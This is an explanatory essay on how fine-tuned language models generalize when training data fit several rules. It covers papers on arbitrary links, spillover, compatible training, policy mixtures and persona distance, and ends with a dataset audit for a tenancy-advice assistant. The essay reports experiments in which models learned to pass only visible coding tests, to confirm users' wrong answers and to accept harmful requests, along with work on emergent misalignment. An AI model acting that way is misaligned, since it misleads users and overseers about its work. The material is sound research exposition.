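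For each person in the test, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 for the most probable. The table gives the best and worst average rank of the expected answer among five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Link in the training data | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
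| Country of birth and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and taste in music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Only five of the ten candidates were of the right type, so a model that knew it had to name a colour, but not which one, would average 2. For the invented links, 17 of the 20 results were better than that. The models therefore learned arbitrary links, though much less reliably than real ones, which they had probably already learned in pretraining. These figures are a best case, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and link and reported only the best test result.

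The effect persisted with 500 real people and random pairings of birthplaces and sports, although one model's results varied too much between runs to be informative.

Whether these answers count as hallucinations depends on outside knowledge. If all four people known to have been born in Brazil program in Assembly, it can be reasonable to guess that a fifth does too, so the experiment can't fully separate blind association from reasonable inference. It does show that a model can generalize a link with no plausible cause from only four examples.

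In the second half of the study, Huang and colleagues explain how training could produce this tendency. They analysed a very small transformer with one attention layer, the component that gathers information from earlier words. There, a value matrix and an output matrix together turn this information into scores for the possible answers. One version of the model learned the two matrices separately, and another learned their product as a single matrix. Both versions can express the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices supplied the missing attributes.

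The reason is that gradient descent keeps a different quantity small in each version. With a single matrix, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. A table with one missing entry gives a simplified picture of the difference:

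| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0, so Raul's entry stays empty. The nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²) for x up to 1 and 1 + x beyond that. It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's row matches Alice's. If the second column were "Programs in Java", the numbers would be the same, because neither norm depends on whether living in Paris influences the other attribute.

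For the full task, Huang and colleagues prove that the version with separate matrices prefers the expected answer to any other by a margin of at least

min{ √(m_train / m_test), 1 },

where m_train is the number of people in a group whose second attribute appears in the training data and m_test the number whose attribute does not. With four and 16 people, the guaranteed margin is 0.5, on a scale where the margin for trained answers is at least 1. It is above zero even if m_train is 1. For the single matrix, the margin over the other possible attributes is exactly zero. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention with fixed weights, and nobody has yet extended it to models with many layers.

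Because the partner organisation's boilerplate and the user's location always appear together, co-occurrence alone can't determine which one the charity's assistant would link to Ontario law.

### Ease of use

One of two such features may be easier for the model to detect. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this predicts which one a model will use. They considered a target feature, which always determines the right answer, and a spurious feature, which often accompanies it. Their prediction combined two quantities:

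- How easily a model can extract each feature. To measure this, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and calculated its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. If the classifier learns quickly, few bits are needed.
- How much evidence there is against the spurious feature, measured as the share of training examples in which it occurs without the target.

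The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the rule based on the 2. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that rule. The description length of this second target was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature.

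The researchers then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the better the models did on average across test sets and levels of evidence. The rank correlation was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5.

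The runs most relevant to underspecification are those in which the target and spurious features always occurred together, so there was no evidence against the spurious one. Even in these runs, models tended to use the target feature when it was the easier of the two to extract. Lovering and colleagues regard ease of extraction after pretraining as a measure of the model's inductive bias, which connects this account to the one about starting weights. They note that their results show a correlation but do not establish a cause. Establishing one would require making a feature easier to extract, for instance through an extra stage of training, and checking whether the model then used it more.

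The charity's boilerplate is a fixed string of words, but users reveal their location in many different ways, so this account predicts that an assistant would rely on the boilerplate until enough examples counted against it, unless pretraining had made the location just as easy to detect. However, someone has to think of the boilerplate before they can measure how easy it is to extract.

### Simplicity

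A more ambitious proposal is that training favours simple rules in general. Researchers tested this on an algorithmic task with two exact candidate rules. Each rule came from a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into one, such as adding hours on a clock. A table can list every result of the operation. The researchers took pairs of groups of equal size and matched their elements so that the two tables agreed on at least half of their entries. They then trained small networks only on the entries where the tables agreed. A network could complete the table according to either group, or just memorise the entries it had seen.

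In their largest experiment, which involved 10,000 networks and two groups of 24 elements each, 6.5% of the networks learned the group of all ways to reorder four objects, 0.5% learned the other group, and 93% learned neither. In another pair, the networks learned only the group in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference, which most people would consider the simpler one. With two groups of 120 elements each, about 4% of 100 networks learned one and 6% the other, too few to reveal a preference.

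The researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted the networks' choice in every pair. Measures taken on the trained networks did somewhat better. Networks that had learned the favoured group of 24 tended to have smaller weights, a lower training loss and a lower local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of a network's solution from how sharply its loss rises when the weights change. But many networks that had learned neither group also had a low coefficient, and the coefficient was so closely correlated with the training loss that the researchers could not separate their effects. These measures also cannot forecast which group a network will learn, because they require a network that has already been trained.

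Another result from this task suggests that even a network that starts with a correct rule can partly lose it once the training data no longer require it. The researchers trained networks until they had fully learned one of the groups, then continued training them on only the entries that both groups share. About 7% of the networks partly lost the group they had learned, while still getting all of the shared entries right.

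What counts as simple also depends on the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every bracket properly closed). All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training and is often thought to favour simple solutions. It made networks with one or three layers more likely to follow the counting rule, but networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule.

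Some of the single-layer networks followed a third rule on new strings, classifying them by the first bracket alone. That rule would have mislabelled half of the negative training examples. The researchers suspect that the networks picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in the training data. A model's behaviour in a new context may therefore come from a rule that does not fit its training data.

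The type of network also matters. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used a similar task and found that LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while the rule transformers learned depended on their settings and random seeds. A preference for simplicity therefore predicts little without specifying what is simple for a particular network.

### Spillover

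Fine-tuning can also change answers to questions that have little to do with its examples, as when answers about economics shifted a model's views on criminal justice. Awasthi and colleagues prove that some of this spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model:

1. Let r₀ be the model's errors on the new examples before fine-tuning. To remove them, the weights must move by at least ‖r₀‖/σ, where σ is the greatest sensitivity of the outputs on those examples to a change in the weights.
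2. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that affect the outputs on those examples. These directions make up the tangent space of the fine-tuning data.
3. Let γ be the smallest effect that a move of length 1 in any of these directions has on the outputs for some other set of questions. Awasthi and colleagues call this the tangent-space overlap.
4. The outputs for the other questions must then change by at least γ‖r₀‖/σ, as a root-mean-square average.

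The regression that started from b = 4 and c = 0 meets the bound exactly. The slope is already correct, so the error at x₂ = 1 is 5 − 4 = 1. The output there depends equally on b and c, so σ = √2. The tangent space is the direction that raises b and c equally, and a move of length 1 along it changes the prediction at x₂ = 0 by 1/√2, which is γ. The bound is therefore 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5, and the untested prediction moved by 0.5, from 0 to 0.5.

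Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound, up to a constant factor, for non-linear models. They assume that the training objective is squared error, the model's output changes smoothly with its weights, and fine-tuning stays close to the starting point.

They tested the idea on a linear model and a small attention network. They pretrained each on two populations of inputs, then changed the labels of a few examples from the first population and fine-tuned on those. They measured spillover as the change in the model's outputs for the second population. Spillover rose with the overlap. Penalizing changes to the weights made the weights move less, but a large overlap still led to large spillover. In another test, they spread the second population over a wider range, so that it lay further from the fine-tuning examples, and spillover increased.

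That last result can be reconciled with the study of political fine-tuning in which shifts were smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations. Distance in meaning differs from distance between input numbers, and texts with similar meanings may well share more tangent directions.

The bound has limits as an explanation of language models' behaviour. It weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, since γ depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere. It also gives a minimum size for the change but not its direction, so it can't predict whether a model will become more conservative or start mentioning goblins. Awasthi and colleagues did not test it on language models.

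Zhang and colleagues found some related evidence in their 32-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the activations for the two sets of prompts overlapped more before fine-tuning, at least when measured at the last word or word fragment of the prompt. This result is a correlation, and it concerns activations rather than the tangent directions in the theorem.

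Broad effects can also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length explained most of the effect when a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Why narrow data generalise so broadly is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

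Another explanation, argued in *Narrow finetuning is different*, is that when all the examples are of one kind, the training objective no longer covers most of the model's behaviour. Unlike broad training, narrow training therefore doesn't penalise the model for odd behaviour elsewhere. In the regression, for example, c can drift because the data lack even a single old example showing y = 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, which would force c to be 0.

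The same essay suggests that narrow training makes its subject too prominent in the model. One contributor to the essay fine-tuned models to believe false facts and found that they mentioned those facts in only loosely related conversations. An informal, unpublished analysis found traces of the facts in the models' intermediate layers before anyone asked about them. When the training data also included generic text, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

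In the essay's discussion, a reader objected that all language model training except pretraining on web text is narrow in this sense, and that leading models show the same problems. The reply was that researchers' fine-tuning datasets are narrower still, so the difference is one of degree. The essay acknowledges that some real applications rely on narrow fine-tuning, such as those customers build through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The charity's assistant would be another example.

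## Experiments in which two behaviours fit the training data equally well

Much of the evidence about inductive bias comes from small networks or from models learning something new. A more direct test is to train a finished language model on prompts where two behaviours give the same answer, then give it prompts where their answers differ.

### Training a model on what it already does

Xu, Westover and colleagues, in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, ran many tests of this kind on production models, usually a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen. In one test, every training prompt asked a general question, such as how to make a cake, and told the model to respond according to the metadata, which read "[lang: English]". The model answered in English, as it had before training. When the test prompts carried the tag "[lang: Spanish]", the original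 model answered in Spanish, but the trained model answered in English.

The training data fitted both "follow the language tag" and "always answer in English". The model already followed the first rule before training, and no training example contradicted it. In this test and several others, the original model did what the training prompts asked at least 95% of the time, and the rate did not rise during training. It is surprising that such training changed the model at all, and more surprising that it made the model worse at following instructions, an ability developers work hard to instil.

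Xu and colleagues were interested in models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Developers who can train such a model only in contexts where it behaves well would like the good behaviour to transfer to other contexts. But in an ordinary assistant, the same transfer can remove a useful response to an instruction.

The table gives the model's main tendency in eight of the tests.

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | What the trained model did in the test |
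|---|---|---|
| Answer in English and in capitals | Answer in Spanish and in capitals | Answered in English |
| Answer the maths question correctly | Make at least one arithmetic mistake | Answered correctly |
| Language tag: English | Language tag: Spanish | Answered in English |
| Language tag: Spanish | Language tag: English | Followed the tag |
| Language tag: English, French or German | Language tag: Spanish | Followed the tag |
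| Language tag: English, British English or Scottish English | Language tag: Spanish | Answered in some form of English |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentioned plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Followed the instruction |

When the tag in the training data could be English, French or German, a model that always answered in English would have got most of the examples wrong. The trained model therefore had to keep using the tag, and it then followed a tag it had not seen in training. Three names for English did not have this effect, presumably because answering in English was right for all of them. The tag's values had to call for clearly different responses. Across their tests, Xu and colleagues found transfer much less often when the training data had this kind of variety.

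In the tenancy example, questions from Manchester, Leeds and Bristol resemble the three kinds of English, because the same law applies to all of them. Questions from England, Scotland and Wales are more like the three languages, because tenancy law differs between those countries. An assistant trained on the second set would have to take the user's location into account, and it might continue to do so for a tenant in Ontario.

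The other contrasts in the table are harder to explain. A model trained on the English tag did not follow the Spanish one, but a model trained on the Spanish tag still followed the English one. The researchers suggest that this is because Qwen's earlier training included much more English than Spanish, but they call this explanation unsatisfying. They do not explain the difference between plants and elephants. In their small trials of inoculation prompting, which means asking for an unwanted trait during training so that it appears less later, the wording of the prompt also determined whether the method worked.

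### Flags, training methods and unrelated data

Some of the prompts told the model to do one thing if a flag was 0 and another if it was not, and then gave the flag's value. In training, the value was always 0. When the researchers changed it to 1, the trained models nearly always still did what the prompt prescribed for 0. Another set of prompts asked for the style of a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and for academic prose otherwise. After training on prompts set in 2025, the model also wrote like a child when the year was 2026.

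To test whether the flag itself was responsible, Xu and colleagues took flag prompts from an earlier project and rewrote them as direct instructions. One original prompt told the model to refuse to write a haiku if a number was below 0.9 and to write it otherwise. In the rewritten version, the training prompts told the model to refuse and the test prompts asked for the haiku. Models were much more likely to carry over the trained behaviour in the flag version. The researchers had written the flag prompts before they thought of this comparison, so they could not have picked them to favour the result.

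The training and test flag prompts differ by only a character or two. The researchers suspect that this similarity makes transfer unusually easy, and they recommend paraphrasing the test prompts as well. A developer who tests an assistant by changing "2025" to "2026" in an otherwise identical prompt may therefore see more transfer than users would. In another comparison, the training prompts warned the model that other prompts might ask for the opposite style, but the warning made little or no difference to transfer.

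The source of the training answers mattered too. The researchers compared four methods with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps:

- fine-tuning on answers written by another model, often GPT-4o mini;
- self-distillation, which is fine-tuning on the model's own answers;
- two forms of reinforcement learning with different reward functions.

All four could cause transfer, but answers from another model caused it most often. The model that wrote those answers would have obeyed the instruction in the test prompts, so the trained model did not pick up a habit of ignoring instructions from it. Training produced a behaviour that neither model had shown before.

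Transfer still occurred in further runs where ordinary instruction-following examples from two public datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca, made up 90% of the training data. Most of these runs needed more steps in total, but fewer than ten times as many, so they needed fewer of the original examples than before. The essay on narrow fine-tuning described earlier argued that broad data restrain odd behaviour because they cover more of what a model does. In these runs, broad data that never included the test instruction did not protect the model's response to it.

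Higher learning rates made transfer more common. In earlier experiments, the same group had lowered the learning rate by a factor of 6 to 30 and increased the number of training steps in proportion. Even six times that many steps sometimes did not produce the transfer they had seen at the high rate. Within the Qwen family, smaller models showed less transfer, although the group had expected larger models to retain their original behaviour better. The number of steps a run needed also varied with the random seed, by a factor of nearly four in the most variable setting.

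### Why training on a familiar behaviour changes anything

If a model already gives the answers it is trained on, it isn't obvious why training would still change it. One possible cause is regularisation, which is any pressure in training that keeps weights small. Xu and colleagues compare the flag prompts to a linear regression in which one input never varies.

The regression with a constant coordinate shows how this works. Suppose earlier training has left the model at b = 5 and c = 0, so that the whole contribution of 5 depends on x₂. The model fits the three points exactly, so gradient descent on the error alone leaves it unchanged. Suppose we then add a small penalty on the square of b but not on the intercept c, as is common in regression. Lowering b and raising c by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing any prediction at x₂ = 1, so training continues until b = 0 and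 c = 5. The model still fits the data exactly, but its predictions no longer depend on x₂, just as the trained Qwen no longer depended on the flag.

This explanation does not account for why the model's response to the flag should fade before its other unused abilities. A reader of the post asked why a model trained on history facts written in capitals would learn to write everything in capitals sooner than it forgets science. Both changes could make the weights smaller while leaving the trained answers intact.

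A second idea is that the model "saves work". If the language tag is English in every prompt, the model can more easily answer in English without reading the tag. Once the tag varies, the model has to read it anyway, and following one more tag value adds little work. This idea fits the results of the tests with several language tags well. But the researchers don't explain the mechanism, and they admit that "work" is hard to define. A model trained on GPT-4o mini's answers has to predict their exact words, and nobody can say in advance whether ignoring the language tag makes that easier.

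The third explanation is that ignoring a formatting instruction would make the training answers slightly more probable, because a model that uses the instruction may occasionally misapply it, for instance by answering in capitals when told not to. A researcher could check this before training by deleting the instruction from the prompt and seeing whether the model predicts the answers better. But this cannot be the general explanation, because self-distillation also causes transfer, and in that case the model already matches its own answers. The researchers also found no strong relation between the shape of a run's loss curve and whether transfer occurred. Their best guess is that no short general theory exists.

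Another reader raised the most serious objection to the experiments, suggesting that the training had damaged instruction-following in general and that the failure to obey a Spanish tag was one of many symptoms. The reader cited an experiment by the company Thinking Machines in which Qwen3-32B scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, after being fine-tuned on its own outputs. Unrelated instruction data would not protect against this damage, since another model had also written those answers.

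The researchers replied that transfer was common at their lower learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where IFEval scores showed little sign of such damage. The reader acknowledged that the objection also does not apply to the transfer seen with reinforcement learning. Still, the researchers tightened their criterion for counting a run as transfer. They had required the model to keep more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and now required the same on Olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a second test of instruction-following. Self-distillation looked stronger under the new criterion because it had done less damage, and the other main conclusions did not change.

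A model can lose almost a tenth of its instruction-following ability and still pass these tests, so the new criterion weakens the objection without refuting it. Two other results also count against the objection. First, the outcome depended on whether the training tag read English or Spanish, and there is no obvious reason why general damage would. Second, when a run had damaged a model's performance on Olympiad problems, about ten further examples often restored it while leaving the transferred behaviour largely in place, so the damage and the behaviour are probably separate. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports a similarly easy repair in models trained on another model's outputs. It tentatively attributes the lost performance to an unfamiliar reasoning style that the model uses badly. A little training in the original style, on unrelated data, recovered most of the loss.

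### A choice between two built-in policies

Nobody knows exactly which behaviours Qwen had available before Xu and colleagues trained it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, avoided this problem by building the alternatives into their models. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each response y to a prompt x. They consider a model that behaves like a weighted mixture of N fixed policies:

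π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ).

The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ behind them. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts. The mixture as a whole then earns R̄ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, and gradient ascent on this quantity changes each ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Policies that earn more than the current average are therefore promoted, and the others decline. Proposition 2.1 in the paper describes the outcome when the policies do not all earn the same reward. Let r* be the highest reward that any of them earns.

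1. **Concentration.** If rᵢ < r*, then wᵢ falls to zero as training continues.
2. **Amplification.** If policies i and j both earn r* and i starts with the greater weight, the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ keeps increasing.

The second part is easier to see after a change of variable. Let vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), so that wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ. v changes at the same rate for any two policies that earn the same reward, and it always decreases for the best policies. If i and j are both among the best, the difference between vⱼ and vᵢ therefore stays fixed while both shrink, and the policy with the smaller v gains relative weight. For example, if vᵢ = 1 and vⱼ = 3, policy i starts with three times the weight of policy j. Once both values have fallen by 0.5, policy i has 2.5/0.5 = 5 times the weight.

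Every rᵢ depends only on training prompts, so neither part of the proposition constrains how the winning policy behaves on other prompts. To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each one. They invented a policy called "Alice", which answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and one called "Bob", which does the reverse. Each begins by stating its name, which makes it easy to see which policy is active.

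The researchers wrote out both policies' responses to 375 questions under both labels and fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with one billion parameters, on the resulting 1,500 examples. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, not on the name.

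On the same questions, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The model now always answered as Alice. The original Gemma had scored 0.65 on these questions, so the model had not lost its knowledge of science. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model always answered as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

Alice's share had doubled, so accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled too. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their tests, in which the model always produced the most probable next word. This exaggerates small imbalances between the policies. In a preliminary check, they instead sampled each word according to its probability, and accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.60.

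The result held up across several changes to the experiment. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Trained context | Other context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
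| Policies give the next letter instead of refusing | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Reading and science questions without labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |
| Policies reason in English or Chinese, without names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

In the version without labels, the model had to recognise the context from the questions, and training on reading comprehension stopped it answering science questions. In the version with two languages, one policy reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly only under label B. The reward again depended only on the final answer, but after training on label B the model reasoned in Chinese on 95% of the label A questions, up from 40%.

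Another experiment replaced the labels with years. The fine-tuning examples mixed three policies in the proportions 80:15:5. Each policy was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 and 2026, respectively) and refuse questions from later years. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 shifted the model mainly to the 2025 policy, which it followed 81% of the time. The 2026 policy would have earned just as much reward, but it started with fewer examples, and amplification favours whichever of two equally rewarded policies is already more common. A second round, on questions from 2026, raised the share of the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 remained at zero throughout.

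Barzdukas and colleagues present this as a possible weakness of regularly retraining a model on recent tasks, since each round may fix the model's behaviour only for the year it covers. But none of the three policies answers questions from 2027, so the result of zero was guaranteed whichever one training selected. The experiment is better evidence about which policy training selects than about how likely real models are to fail in this way.

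The researchers call their construction deliberately simple and artificial, and they claim only to have shown that such failures can occur. A developer would want the model to answer the question whatever its label, but that rule was missing from the fine-tuning examples. The original Gemma had followed the rule. Reinforcement learning could in principle have restored it but did not, and no reward depended on restoring it.

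### Distance from the default persona

In the experiments with mixtures, the researchers knew in advance which behaviour belonged to which context. Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns a new habit under one system prompt and the data don't show whether the habit should be limited to that prompt. Their goblin experiments, described earlier, were part of a larger study of 120 fine-tuned models.

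They propose a persona hierarchy model, in which a language model has a default persona, the character it shows when no system prompt asks for another. A system prompt can evoke a local persona on top of it, but the default persona still influences behaviour. If the training prompt evokes something close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona itself, and the habit spreads to other prompts. If the training prompt evokes a very different character, fine-tuning mostly changes the local persona, and the habit stays confined to that prompt.

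Zhao and colleagues motivated the idea with a small experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they added a system prompt with an instruction to refuse them, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26%, while the original model had accepted none under the same prompt.

To measure how far a habit spreads, let B(s; s_tr) be the rate at which a model trained under the prompt s_tr shows the habit under the prompt s. The narrowness of the training prompt is

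Δ(s_tr) = B(s_tr; s_tr) − average of B(s; s_tr) over the other prompts s.

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the habit. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, which gives a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. A low value means that the habit spread widely, provided the model learned it, because a model that learned nothing would also score close to zero.

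The study covered four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. For each habit, the researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured each prompt's distance from the default persona. They ran the original model on 10,000 web texts with and without the system prompt, and averaged its activations at the last word or word fragment of the input in each case. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, taken over a band of middle layers.

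Prompts further from the default gave narrower results. Averaged over the four habits, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for only about half of the variation between prompts for Qwen and about a third for Llama. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the prompts, were 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues note that the relation was stronger for some habits than for others, and they recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how narrow the result will be.

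They also used activation patching to look for the place in the model that supports each habit. While a fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with the original model's and checked whether the habit weakened. They did this at the part of the input that contains the system prompt and at the standard header that introduces the assistant's reply, which is the same in every context. For one model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under the helpful-assistant prompt, restoring the original activations at the header in layer 16 cut the rate of cheating from 72% to 46%.

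In the models for goblins and coding tests, habits that stayed narrow depended more on positions in the system prompt, and habits that spread depended more on the shared header. This fits the idea of a shared default with local additions. It also fits a simpler description: some habits depend on cues in the system prompt and others do not. That could be true whether or not the model has anything like a hierarchy of personas.

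Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the distance before training. In the first, the researchers taught a model one habit without a system prompt, then a second habit under another prompt. The first stage made the second habit less narrow in every combination they tried. For example, learning about goblins first reduced the narrowness of the habit of confirming wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points. It also moved the later training prompts closer to the default.

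The reductions were largest when both stages trained the same habit. These reductions are partly trivial, because the first stage had already trained the habit outside the second prompt. The rates under the other prompts help to separate the two effects.

| Habit | After the first stage only | After the second stage only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
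| Confirming wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Passing only visible tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

The second stage of goblin training had almost no effect outside its own prompt when used alone. When it followed the first stage, it raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The earlier training therefore made the effect of the later training spread more widely, in addition to what it had taught directly.

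In the second kind of intervention, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to web texts under a system prompt as it would without one. For a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor, this reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the intervention. For the goblin habit, the reduction was much smaller, from 61.9 to 51.3. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and habit.

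A control experiment trained the model to respond as one unrelated persona under the prompt for another. This left the mentor prompt's distance almost unchanged at 0.0211, yet the narrowness of confirming wrong answers fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points, and that of cheating on tests rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Extra training can evidently shift these figures by several points without much change in distance. The large drops after alignment with the default therefore still support the persona account, but the smaller ones are weak evidence for it. If the account is right, penalising changes to the default persona during training might also confine a habit.

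### What the results predict together

The experiments agree most about arbitrary markers. A model trained on prompts in which a flag always had the same value usually behaved the same afterward whatever the flag's value. Zhao and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with the same session number in every system prompt. The model later gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that number in the prompt and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. When the training prompt instead told the model it was a homunculus, an artificial creature from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% with that prompt and 27.7% under others. A marker that never varies in training is therefore a poor way to confine a behaviour, at least when it does little to change the model's character.

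Labels A and B were also arbitrary, but the model in the mixture experiment still used them because Alice and Bob had each responded differently under the two labels during the earlier fine-tuning. Whichever policy reinforcement learning then selected already depended on the label. The result with language tags supports this explanation, since the model kept using the tag when different tag values had required different responses.

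The persona account may also explain the results for the English and Spanish tags. Answering in English may be close to Qwen's default, so training under the English tag would change the shared part of the model and the behaviour would spread beyond the tag. Answering in Spanish may be further from the default and stay tied to its tag. This is conjecture, because nobody has measured these distances for those prompts. Researchers could make the same measurement for plants and elephants, where none of the accounts gives a reason to expect different outcomes.

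The mixture account appears to predict one result wrongly. Suppose the original Qwen is a mixture that follows the language tag 95% of the time and answers in English regardless of the tag 5% of the time. On prompts with the English tag, both policies earn the same reward. If they are the only two policies, their shares of the mixture stay the same. If there is also a worse policy, both gain share at its expense, and amplification widens the lead of the policy that follows the tag. In neither case should the model switch to always answering in English. Yet Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes caused this switch, though less often than fine-tuning on another model's answers. The proposition would allow a switch if ignoring the tag earned slightly more reward in training. Otherwise, something outside the mixture, such as regularisation, must be responsible.

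These findings suggest some risk that training the charity's tenancy assistant will weaken the original model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's location. Every training question comes from England and calls for English law. If the system prompt merely describes a helpful assistant, the persona account predicts that the habit of applying English law will spread widely. But the clue to the Ontario tenant's location is a remark in the middle of her message, whereas Xu and colleagues varied explicit instructions and Zhao and colleagues varied system prompts. Zhao and colleagues say it remains open whether their results extend to contexts that a user only implies.

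## Listing the open attributes and forecasting the outcome before training

A developer can find many of the gaps in a dataset before training by going through its attributes one by one. Forecasting which rule a model will follow at each gap is harder. Some forecasting methods need only the original model, while others need models that have already been fine-tuned.

### An audit of the dataset

The audit has six steps:

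1. List the attributes that could differ between the training examples and later use. Useful headings are the user, place, time, language, format, system prompt and purpose.
2. Draw a random sample of examples and label each one for every attribute.
3. Mark the attributes that never vary, and those that vary only in step with another.
4. For each marked attribute, write down the rules that fit the sample.
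5. Write one input on which those rules lead to different answers. If nobody can think of one, drop the attribute.
6. Rank the remaining attributes by the cost of a wrong choice.

A larger sample is more likely to include rare values. If a share p of the examples has some value, a random sample of n examples misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 5% chance of missing a value that occurs in 1% of the data. Missing such a value can matter. For example, a few dozen questions from Scotland, answered under Scots law, would be evidence against the rule "always apply English law".

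The developer can find attributes that vary together by counting how often each combination of their values occurs. In the archive enlarged with the partner's Ontario questions, for example, two of the four combinations of place and boilerplate never occur. Counting only pairs of attributes will miss an attribute that depends on two others jointly.

Si, Friedman and colleagues made such lists for several standard language tasks in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). For reviews labelled positive or negative, they considered whether the label might instead depend on the subject (films or restaurants), the length, the final punctuation mark, the use of capitals or the presence of a word such as "food". Someone thinking only about the meaning of the reviews would probably leave out most of these.

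For the charity's original archive, a short audit might look like this, with the costliest attributes first:

| Attribute and its value in the data | Two compatible rules | Input that separates them | Cost of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: the same few years | Apply the law of those years, or current law | A tenant describes a notice served after the law changed | High, and it affects English users too |
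| Place: England | Apply English law, or the law of the user's place | A tenant mentions a hearing at Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board | High for each person, but few people |
| User: nearly always a tenant | Advise everyone as a tenant, or according to their role | A landlord asks how to end a tenancy | Medium |
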